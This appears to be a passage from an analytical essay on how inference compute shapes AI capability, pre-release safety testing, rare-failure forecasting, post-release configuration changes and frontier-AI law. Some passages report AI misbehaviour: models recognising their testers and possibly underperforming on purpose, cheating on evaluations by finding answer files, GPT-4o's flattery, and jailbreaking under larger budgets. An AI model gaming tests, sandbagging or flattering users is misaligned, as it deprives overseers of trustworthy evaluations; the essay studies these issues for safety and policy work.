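| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the last two were small partly because the budgets were already large. The FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early on that set, while later ones mostly kept improving. Performance does plateau, then, but developers have been pushing the plateau to larger budgets, as Ord expected.

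Performance can keep rising with more inference compute even when that compute would be better used another way. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compares long agent sessions with starting again repeatedly and keeping the best attempt. It measures progress in Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing. If one group has *n* independent attempts and another has *m*, the odds that the first group contains the best attempt are *n* to *m*, so making ten times as many attempts always adds exactly 400 points.

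Four agent systems, including Claude Code and Codex, worked on 14 open-ended problems with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. They improved throughout. Several at first gained more than 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in tokens, but all were gaining less than that by the end. On one packing puzzle, splitting the budget between three sessions scored 264 points higher than using one long session and 355 points higher than using ten short ones. Elo measures only which solution is better, not by how much, so scores can keep rising while the solutions barely improve.

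Newer agents may keep improving for longer within a single run. In *Infrathon* (2026), which tests how well agents optimise AI software, one long run beat the best of two or four shorter runs in nine of twelve comparisons with equal GPU time. GPT-6 Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on three of the six. But *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), which studied agents that train other models, found that extra tokens had limited benefit on harder tasks. When a task required a different strategy from the one the agent started with, the agent spent the extra tokens refining its original strategy.

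None of these studies sorts models by training compute, so they don't show how much inference compute it takes to replace a given amount of training compute. They do show that newer models make better use of large inference budgets. Although newer models often have more training, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a model below it may well be able to make good use of 50 million tokens.

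### Whether good behaviour trades at the same rate

All these curves measure capability. An exchange rate compares two slopes:

$$\text{orders of inference per order of training} = \frac{\text{gain from ten times more training}}{\text{gain from ten times more inference}}$$

More training compute and more inference compute both usually raise a benchmark score, but more training compute may not improve a model's behaviour. In earlier research cited by Zaremba and colleagues, models with more pre-training compute tended to be less robust to jailbreaks. If more training compute doesn't improve behaviour by itself, a small model has no gap to close with more inference compute, and an exchange rate between the two is meaningless. Safety training, which may use little compute, could affect behaviour far more than the total amount of training compute does.

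The gain from extra inference depends on whether anything can recognise a better answer. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studied a simplified mathematical model in which a reward selects among sampled answers. Extra inference beat extra training when the reward model was good and the task was easy enough, but its advantage shrank as the task got harder. Checking whether a model was cautious is harder than checking whether code works, so behaviour is closer to the hard-to-check answers in Villalobos and Atkinson's table. The largest saving for those is tenfold, compared with 1,000-fold for answers that are easy to check.

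The closest evidence comes from McFadyen and colleagues' results on HealthBench, which scores medical conversations against criteria written by doctors. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and extending the budget to 10 million added only 0.3 points. Scores did improve when the models could submit several answers and only the best one counted. But the models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a user who saw only the last answer would have missed much of the benefit. HealthBench measures medical quality more than alignment, and the grader was GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model that may have overlooked some improvements.

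This could leave a lightly trained model with uneven gains. An attacker who gives it 10,000 times more inference can check automatically whether each break-in attempt worked, and so gets a favourable exchange rate between inference and training compute. A company that uses the same amount of inference to make the model careful has to rely on an imperfect scorer, so it gets a worse rate. The attacker's rate matters more for a law concerned with dangerous capability, and the model's good behaviour may not improve along with its hacking.

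To measure the second rate, researchers would need several models trained with different amounts of compute but the same kind of data and the same safety training. They would run each model with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times the usual inference compute, then count both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. The judge should be separate from the scorer that selects the answers, because otherwise answers that exploit the scorer's flaws would be counted as good. The compute used to train the scorer should also count, because a small model guided by a 70-billion-parameter reward model benefits from that model's training. If the equal-behaviour curves had the same L shape and slope as the capability curves, inference compute could replace training compute at the same rate for good behaviour as for capability. The two gpt-oss models would be an inexpensive starting point, though two models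 are too few to draw a curve.

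## What evaluations before release can and cannot show

The results of pre-release tests also depend on inference compute. A pre-deployment evaluation measures a model's abilities or behaviour, but to run one, testers must choose a prompt, tools, sampling settings and a token limit. Each result therefore describes the model's weights under one deployment configuration and inference budget, and the people who later run the model may choose others.

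Testing a model with a different amount of inference compute than it will have in use can understate its capabilities or overstate its safety. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 2% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure, but a user who makes 100 attempts, and can tell when one has worked, has an 87% chance of success. Now suppose a tester evaluates the best-of-16 version of the painkiller service and finds that 97% of answers include the warning. If the company later switches to best-of-4 to save money, only 59% will, even though the original test was accurate.

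### What a tester has to fix

McFadyen and colleagues, whose large-budget experiments appeared in the previous section, had to settle six things before they could score a model:

1. **Tokens.** Each run had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens on the main benchmarks, counting everything the model read, wrote and reasoned.
2. **Memory.** When a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and continued from the summary.
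3. **Tools.** Models had a command line and Python for the programming and mathematics tasks, and no tools for the question sets.
4. **Attempts.** Each task got five separate runs under each feedback rule, with up to 999 submissions per run. A run ended early if the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.
5. **Feedback.** In half of the runs, the software told the model whether each submission was right. In the other half, it only confirmed that it had saved the answer.
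6. **Scoring.** The best submission counted, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one.

The rules on attempts and feedback alone can double a score. These are approximate averages for six models on Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert questions:

| Rule | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Only the first submission counts | 24% |
| Many submissions, no feedback | 33% |
| Many submissions, with feedback | 50% |

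Splitting the same token budget into ten short runs also raised the share of questions solved, from 42% with one long run to 61%. Both figures are averages over the two feedback rules, and a question counted as solved if any of the ten short runs got it right. On research-level mathematics the average gain was only about three points, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

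Which of these scores is right depends on whose use of the model the tester wants to predict. Someone asking an obscure factual question has no answer key, so they cannot get the 50% score. But an attacker who runs an exploit finds out immediately whether it worked, so feedback is realistic in that case.

A single report can also use different counting rules. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's average success rate on one set of attack scenarios is 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of smaller challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once. The second figure can be high even if the model usually fails, because a model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

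The tester also has to decide whether to leave the safeguards on. A test with filters and refusals switched off measures what the model could do for someone who got past them, while a test with them on measures what the product will do for an ordinary user or for an attacker of a given skill. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report both results, and that most report only one. People need the result without safeguards to prepare for a jailbreak or stolen weights, and the result with safeguards to know whether the safeguards work.

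### When the budget hides an ability

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A tester who set a limit of 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could complete the attack with a larger budget.

The size of this effect depends on the starting token budget. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues found much smaller gains on the same benchmarks because they started from the largest budgets other evaluators normally use. Most of the benefit on these tasks therefore comes before the usual limit. On AISI's own hacking tasks, however, all ten models were still improving at 50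 million tokens.

AISI says this is because longer tasks need more tokens. It found the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each of 78 AISI tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit evaluator. This minimum rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens, although individual tasks vary widely.

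This matters for METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take on each task, runs the model on all of them, and fits a curve such as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. An evaluator can also use a stricter standard. With β = 1, a model with a horizon of 8 hours at 50% success has a horizon of 2 hours at 80%.

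A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers measured success on them and shortens the estimated horizon. For one recent model, AISI's estimate of the 80% horizon on hacking tasks was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and 4 hours with 50 million. The limit also affects estimates of progress, because newer models gain more from large budgets. Using the smaller budget, AISI had estimated that horizons double every 4.7 months. For models released in the year before its mid-2026 post, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If those models' horizons doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget, they would double about every 2.9 months with the larger one.

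These results are mostly about hacking, where an agent can check its own work. AISI notes that METR's results suggest performance may not keep rising this way on all software engineering tasks.

A small token budget in testing can also make a model appear to be below a safety threshold that it actually exceeds. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published company policies, seven of which include a commitment to avoid this kind of error through elicitation, meaning an effort to bring out the most a model can do.

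People disagree about how far that effort should go. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew the reply that the most capable version doesn't exist yet at release, because other people will later fine-tune the model and build better software around it. Another reply countered that companies sometimes already have specialised internal versions and don't seem to test those either. Both points seem right, and a developer can still test the versions it has even though it can't test what others will build later.

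Evaluators can choose a test budget by estimating what an attacker would pay. Cerruti argues in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* that a model can look safe in a limited test and be unsafe against attackers who spend as much as the result is worth to them. AISI and Irregular use a measure that suits this approach, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at small budgets because almost no attempts succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again as more money goes into attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point shows what an efficient criminal would pay for each success, but a government that badly wants to get into one network may keep spending well past that point.

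### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The most striking recent result is from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months and, unlike in earlier tests, did not deliberately leave a way in. The results below are from AISI's December 2026 announcement, as reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

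| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

A model with a perfect score over twelve attempts could have a true success rate somewhat below 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. A true rate below half is very unlikely.

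AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results therefore don't reflect public deployment. AISI also used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. All of these conditions, except perhaps the pre-release version, made success more likely than it would be for a member of the public attacking a real company. However, the test is a reasonable guide to what someone with stolen weights, or with a reliable way around the safeguards, could do against an unmonitored network, and $168 is very little money for such an attacker.

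The test also shows that time can be a tighter limit than money. Twelve runs at the median cost come to about $2,000, but they take about 185 hours in total. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, so it must have run several at once. More machines can't shorten a single run, and a typical run by GPT-6 Astra took nearly two days. In July 2026, some outside testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A tester with three days can afford to run GPT-6 Astra many times in parallel but has no time to study a failure, change the setup and try again.

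### When the tested version is safer than the live one

Testers make the opposite error when they use stronger safeguards, or more inference compute for safety, than the live product does. A developer might test a model's jailbreak resistance at its highest reasoning effort while most customers use a lower default. As an earlier section described, human attackers needed about half as many attempts to break o1-preview at its lowest reasoning level as at its highest. Coding tools also choose effort levels for their users, and one ran GPT-5.6-Sol at low effort, so a safety score from a high-effort test wouldn't apply to that tool.

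OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Safeguards can also vary between users of the same model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can be set to refuse a wider range of requests, and it uses this setting for accounts that it considers higher risk. Testing the model from one of these accounts would therefore give different results from testing it from other accounts.

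The 91.5% figure also can't be combined with AISI's result to find the chance that someone could use the public model to break into a company. An attacker would have a 59% chance of at least one successful jailbreak in ten tries if each try had an independent 8.5% chance of working, but one person's attempts tend to fail for the same reason, and OpenAI may notice the account. A network attack also requires the model to keep complying for hours, whereas someone who wants a dangerous recipe needs only one answer. Measuring the chance of a break-in would require testers to attempt the whole attack while trying to get past the live safeguards.

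A test can also overstate safety because the model recognises it as a test. AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, inside a sealed test environment, and the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of a person running the system. A model that can identify its testers could behave better than it would in live use, or deliberately perform badly on a dangerous task. Cheating can inflate a score. AISI found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that finds the answer file hasn't shown that it can do the task. A larger compute budget fixes neither problem and may give a model more time to find the answer file.

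### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Even if the tested configuration is identical to the live one, the number of answers is not. If each answer has an independent chance *p* of containing a particular failure, the chance of at least one failure in *k* answers is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose that *p* is one in a million.

| Answers | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
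| 1,000 (a typical test) | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 10 million (live use) | 99.995% | 10 |

The test will almost certainly find nothing, and the live service will almost certainly fail.

A test that finds no failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were 3/*k*, a test of *k* answers would find no failures only about 5% of the time. So 1,000 answers without a failure are good evidence that the rate is below 0.3%. But a rate just below 0.3% would still produce nearly 30,000 failures in 10 million answers.

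A tester needs about 3 million clean answers to show in this way that the rate is below one in a million. For short answers this is affordable, at $6,600 in total if we use the invented price of $0.0022 to generate and score each one. Scoring them accurately may be harder. If the scorer wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, someone has to read about 300 false alarms. For long agent tasks the method is unaffordable, because 3 million runs at $168 each would cost about $500 million.

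The configuration matters here too, because *p* depends on the whole system. If the live service uses best-of-16 with a reward model that scores the failure above other answers, the rate rises to about 16 in a million, and 10 million answers contain about 160 failures. If the service instead adds a filter that catches 99% of failures, the expected number of failures falls to 0.1, and the chance of any failure is about 10%. A tester who examined only the reference model would get the same result in both cases.

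### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, estimates the probability that a given request produces a harmful answer, which it calls the request's elicitation probability. An ordinary test records only whether one answer was harmful, so it will almost always give the same result for a request that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 as for one that it always refuses, even though their elicitation probabilities differ.

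If request *i* has elicitation probability *p*ᵢ, and the model answers each of *n* requests once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This is the earlier formula without the assumption that every request is equally risky. In practice, much of the risk comes from the few worst requests, so the problem is to predict how bad the worst request will be among many more than anyone has tested. The method works like this:

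1. Collect a test set of, say, 1,000 requests.
2. Calculate each one's elicitation probability. For a specific harmful text, the model's own token probabilities give this directly, without drawing thousands of answers.
3. Take the ten highest and fit a line to how they increase with rarity.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in live use.

Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* exceeds. The line in step 3 amounts to assuming that

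$$-\ln Q(n) = K\,n^{-c}$$

for some constants *K* and *c*. This is easier to see in an invented example. Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of three quarters. The formula predicts the same factor for every further tenfold increase, so it gives 10⁻⁴·⁵ for one request in 10,000 and about 10⁻³·⁴, or 1 in 2,400, for one in 100,000. None of the 1,000 test requests would have looked dangerous. But an attacker who found that worst request and sent it 2,400 times would have a 63% chance of getting a harmful answer, which is another case where a larger inference budget brings out something that a small test misses.

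Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, so the researchers could compare each forecast with the results from a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

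Across all the test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the single worst request were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of between 3.5 and 6 orders of magnitude, which is too far off to be useful. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they could lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

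The forecasts also assume that live requests resemble the test requests. Jones and colleagues considered only attackers who don't adapt, whereas real attackers learn from refusals. The line depends on just ten data points, so one unusual request can shift it a lot. The method worked over at most three orders of magnitude, so a developer that expects a billion requests would have to test about a million. That is possible when a single pass through the model gives the probability, but not for agent tasks that take hours.

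Despite these problems, the method is much better than reporting that 1,000 tests found no failures, because it gives the developer a number that live monitoring can later prove wrong.

### Whether fixed-budget tests go stale

Luiz Felipe Caparelli Piochi argues in *The Inference Gap* that evaluations at a fixed inference budget can't describe how a model will behave when someone later runs it with a larger one. The paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, calls this the evaluation staleness gap. Its example is a cybersecurity agent whose base model scores below the danger threshold in a standard test. With tools for running code and searching the web, the same model can look for weaknesses, try an attack, read about newly published flaws and try again. The paper proposes running dangerous-capability tests at the largest budget the deployed product allows.

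The usual reply to Caparelli Piochi's objection is that a tester can measure results at several compute budgets and draw a curve, and this is often enough. Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the same conference, proposed reporting performance against compute instead of a single number, and AISI now tests advanced models at several budgets. If the curve levels off well below the largest plausible budget, more compute probably won't change the result much, at least with the same tools. If it is still rising, the last score is a lower limit, and the tester can at least report it as one.

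I think the objection is right about single-budget tests but too pessimistic about curves. The proposed remedy is also weaker than it seems, because a limit on each request doesn't limit the total. A user can send a hundred requests at the maximum and combine the results, and an open-weight model has no maximum. Falling prices cause a similar problem. If the price per token falls tenfold in a year, someone who could afford 50 million tokens at release can then afford 500 million. A test at today's largest budget would be out of date even if the developer had changed nothing.

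That makes it important to know when extending a curve is reasonable. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of a curve by comparing the score at the token limit with the score at half of it:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{score at limit} - \text{score at half the limit}}{\log_{10} 2}$$

They treat a curve as nearly flat if its slope is less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of runs within 25 million tokens and in 43% within 50 million. The slope is about 10 points, so a straight-line forecast for 500 million tokens is 53%. But with 71 tasks run five times each, or 355 runs, the slope depends on about eleven runs that succeeded between 25 and 50 million tokens. Chance alone could easily make the slope 7 or 13 points. The forecast also ignores any later levelling off, which Ruiloba Portilla found to be common, so it is more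 likely to be too high than too low if nothing else changes.

A forecast like this is fairly trustworthy if the model, tools, prompts and scoring are the same at every budget, the score has risen steadily across at least two orders of magnitude of budget, and the forecast extends at most about one order of magnitude further. These limits are my judgement, not an established rule. A tester can check them by setting aside the results from the largest budget and trying to predict them from the others. In mid-2026, AISI still listed how to estimate high-budget performance from lower-budget runs as an open question.

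Partial scores help when a task is too hard for small budgets. The attack in The Last Ones has 32 steps, and AISI counts how many of them a model completes. If a tester had run it with 1, 3 and 10 million tokens, a rise from, say, 6 steps to 14 would have been a warning that complete attacks might follow with larger budgets. If the tester had recorded only complete attacks, all three scores would have been zero, and the obvious forecast would have been zero at any budget.

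Extrapolation fails when something other than the budget changes. A new tool, more fine-tuning or a new model changes the curve. No one could have predicted from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy that its successors would succeed every time.

It is also much less reliable for behaviour than for capability. An agent given more tokens keeps any solution it has already found, so its chance of having solved a task cannot fall as the budget grows. Alignment quality can improve and then worsen, as it does when best-of-n passes its hacking threshold, and a tester who stopped at *n* = 16 would miss the decline at *n* = 500. Testers should therefore measure behaviour at the settings the company will use, and at the allowed settings that use the least and most compute.

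## Changes made after release and the duties they trigger

A safety test run at the settings a company plans to use stays accurate only while the company keeps those settings. Developers often change products after release, and most kinds of change do not alter the model's weights.

| What changes | Are the weights the same? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model, through further training | No | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
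| System prompt | Yes | Grok, May and July 2025 |
| Misuse filters | Yes | A company loosens or replaces a classifier |
| Scorer, or number of answers it ranks | Yes | Best-of-16 becomes best-of-2 |
| Sampling settings and the code that picks tokens | Yes | Claude, August 2025 |
| Routing | Each model keeps its weights, but a different model or server may answer | Claude, August 2025 |
| Reasoning effort | Yes | Claude Code, March 2026 |

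Filters and scorers are often models with their own weights, so "the same weights" here refers only to the model that writes the answers.

### What companies have admitted

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the model's weights. By OpenAI's account, it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, though some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off. The update reached all users by April 25, and they soon complained. Late on April 27 OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, which was the quickest fix and left the weights unchanged. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took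 about 24 hours.

xAI's chatbot Grok went wrong twice that year with no change to its weights. Early on May 14, according to xAI, someone altered the prompt of the Grok bot on the social network X without authorisation, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. Users noticed within hours, and the replies seem to have stopped the same day. xAI promised to publish its prompts, review every change to them and monitor the bot around the clock.

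On July 7, an update to the software around Grok brought back old instructions, including one telling it not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Grok then echoed extremist posts and praised Hitler, and users spread screenshots. xAI says it saw the problem the next morning. It switched the bot off that afternoon, after the update had been active for 16 hours. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

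Anthropic's faults were less dramatic and lasted longer. In a September 2025 postmortem, it described three overlapping bugs:

- **Routing.** From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, after a routine change to load balancing. Anthropic began rolling out a fix on September 4.
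- **Corrupted output.** From August 25 to September 2, a misconfiguration on some servers made the models occasionally produce Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code.
- **Token selection.** New code, also deployed on August 25, exposed a compiler bug that sometimes left the most probable tokens out of the draw. Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for another model on September 12.

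Users complained about a decline in Claude's quality that Anthropic's evaluations had missed, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

In the clearest case of a changed effort setting, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding tool, from high to medium on March 4, 2026, because long waits at high effort could make the tool look frozen. Users found the tool less capable, and Anthropic restored the old default on April 7. On April 16 it added an instruction to the tool's system prompt to make answers shorter. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a drop of about 3% on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

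Except for the GPT-4o update, retesting the same weights in their original configuration would have revealed none of these faults. The offensive replies ended within about a day, while the milder drops in quality took up to a month to fix. These are only the faults that were visible enough for a company to explain in public. If the painkiller service cut its samples from sixteen to four, each user would see one plausible answer, with no strange characters or insults, and have no way to know that a warning was missing.

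### When the EU expects an updated report

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers of systemic-risk models one way to meet their duties under the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, developers that sign the code give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model. The report explains why the model's risks are acceptable, lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, describes the safety measures, and includes the system prompt.

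Measure 7.6 of the Code requires an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. One example is a material change in the model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave) or its affordances (such as the tools and computing power available to it). The measure lists further post-training, access to more tools and an "increase in inference compute" as ways this could happen, but doesn't mention a decrease in inference compute.

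If the developer changes a model deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market. For other changes, it has a reasonable time to do so after it learns of the problem. The developer must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when their capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed.

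The emphasis on systemic risk excludes a lot of bad behaviour. The Code requires every signatory to consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. GPT-4o's update was further post-training, which the Code lists, but the developer would still have had to decide whether flattery undermined its case on manipulation. Grok's new prompt would have made the system prompt in a Model Report outdated. That alone wouldn't require an immediate update to the report, and a 16-hour fault would probably be over before anyone had finished the update.

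Most of these cases also came too early for the duties to apply. According to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers, the duties began on August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of those models. The 2026 effort change involved newer models, so it is the first of these cases to which the duties clearly applied, assuming the models count as posing systemic risk. It also decreased inference compute, and the Code leaves out decreases.

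### "Substantially modified" in the state laws

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a new transparency report before or when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't define the phrase, but large developers must explain in their published risk frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

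The text of SB 53 can be read either way on whether a change of settings could qualify. It defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that works out how to generate outputs from its input, which could include the software that draws several answers and picks one. But the phrase "other material modifications" appears in its rule for counting training compute, next to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which suggests changes to the weights. The narrower reading seems more natural, though a developer could still adopt the broader one in its framework.

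New York copied this approach. The amended RAISE Act takes its framework requirements from California and requires a matching transparency report, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says the framework must cover when a model is modified enough to require disclosure. Illinois's SB 315 also requires a report for a substantial modification, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the law doesn't define "substantial".

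Letting developers write the test spares legislatures from writing a single rule for prompts, filters and sampling, which would be hard to do. A published test also gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. But a developer can choose a test that ignores inference settings, and two developers could make the same change with different legal results.

### Cutting best-of-16 to best-of-2

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, earns billions of dollars a year and has signed the EU Code. It runs best-of-16 with a safety scorer on requests about chemistry and biology. For one kind of disguised weapons request, half the reference model's answers contain dangerous details, and the scorer always ranks those answers last. If the answers are independent, best-of-16 returns a dangerous one only when all 16 are dangerous, which happens once in 65,536 requests. The developer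 then cuts *n* from 16 to 2 to save money, and the rate rises to one in four.

The developer also runs the painkiller service, where the same cut reduces the share of answers with a warning from 97% to 36%. The weights don't change in either product.

| Rule | Weapons safeguard | Painkiller warnings |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Risk assessment and updated report before the cut, on the better reading | Probably no update |
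| EU compute threshold | No new notification | No new notification |
| SB 53, transparency report | Unclear | Unclear, but less likely |
| SB 53, risk framework | Publish any material change within 30 days | Probably nothing |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California, but framework duties start in 2028 | Much as in California |

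A decrease in inference compute could still require an update even though the Code doesn't mention decreases, because Measure 7.6 gives examples, not a complete list. The Code also recognises that inference compute can affect how well safety measures work. A developer whose case for acceptable risk depends on sixteen answers should also have listed a cut in that number as a condition that would invalidate the case. If such a condition occurs, that is itself a ground for an update.

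The Code's examples include extra tools and extra inference compute, neither of which changes the weights. Its glossary also treats setups with different safety measures as different versions of the same model. It is therefore hard for a developer to argue that the duty to report a deliberate change "to a model" beforehand doesn't cover a change to *n* because *n* is only a number in the serving software.

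Leaving out the painkiller warning, by contrast, isn't a systemic risk under the EU's definition, which covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A much weaker model could leave out the same warning. The harm to users may still be real and common.

A developer that hasn't signed the Code must still assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, but it can choose another way to show that it does. Enforcement so far has mostly consisted of technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The AI Office and a developer could therefore settle an unclear case like this one in private, and other companies might never learn the answer.

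In California, a large developer has to follow its own published framework. If the framework promises best-of-16 for dangerous subjects, the developer can't make that cut without also changing the framework and publishing the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. If it promises only "appropriate safeguards", the cut may not require any change to the framework, so the law gives developers some reason to be vague. The law also lets a developer wait up to a month before telling the public about a change, whereas the Code requires the developer to finish its assessment first.

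SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. After the cut, the developer couldn't tell customers that it still compares sixteen answers for each weapons-related request. It is less clear whether the developer makes a false statement by leaving a transparency report online that was accurate when published.

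Illinois will add outside audits. The audit and framework duties begin on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The framework must describe how the developer ensures that it is carried out, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). If a developer promised sixteen answers but the live system was set to two, an auditor who compared the numbers would find the mismatch, but this could take most of a year because the audits are annual.

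A developer could also make the cut gradually:

| *n* | Chance of a dangerous answer |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1 in 65,536 |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 |
| 4 | 1 in 16 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 |

The first step makes a dangerous answer sixteen times as likely, but it might look too small to matter. The Code handles this fairly well because the developer has to check whether the original justification still holds, which means considering the total change. The state laws refer to a modified version of an "existing" model, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether to compare each step with the one before it or with the version in the last report.

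### When another company changes the settings

The EU guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the developer of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The suggested test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others.

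Changing *n* uses no training compute, so the company passes no threshold by raising or lowering it. The company could even train a new scorer without adding to its counted compute, because the European Commission says developers need not count compute used to train separate reward models.

The test can also miss changes to the weights. The threshold for Qwen3-8B, a third of its training compute, is about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Training the model for 100 more steps, each with sixteen examples of 500 tokens, takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 15 million times less. Yet in research described earlier, 100 steps on harmless examples undid a model's safety training. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the test, and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

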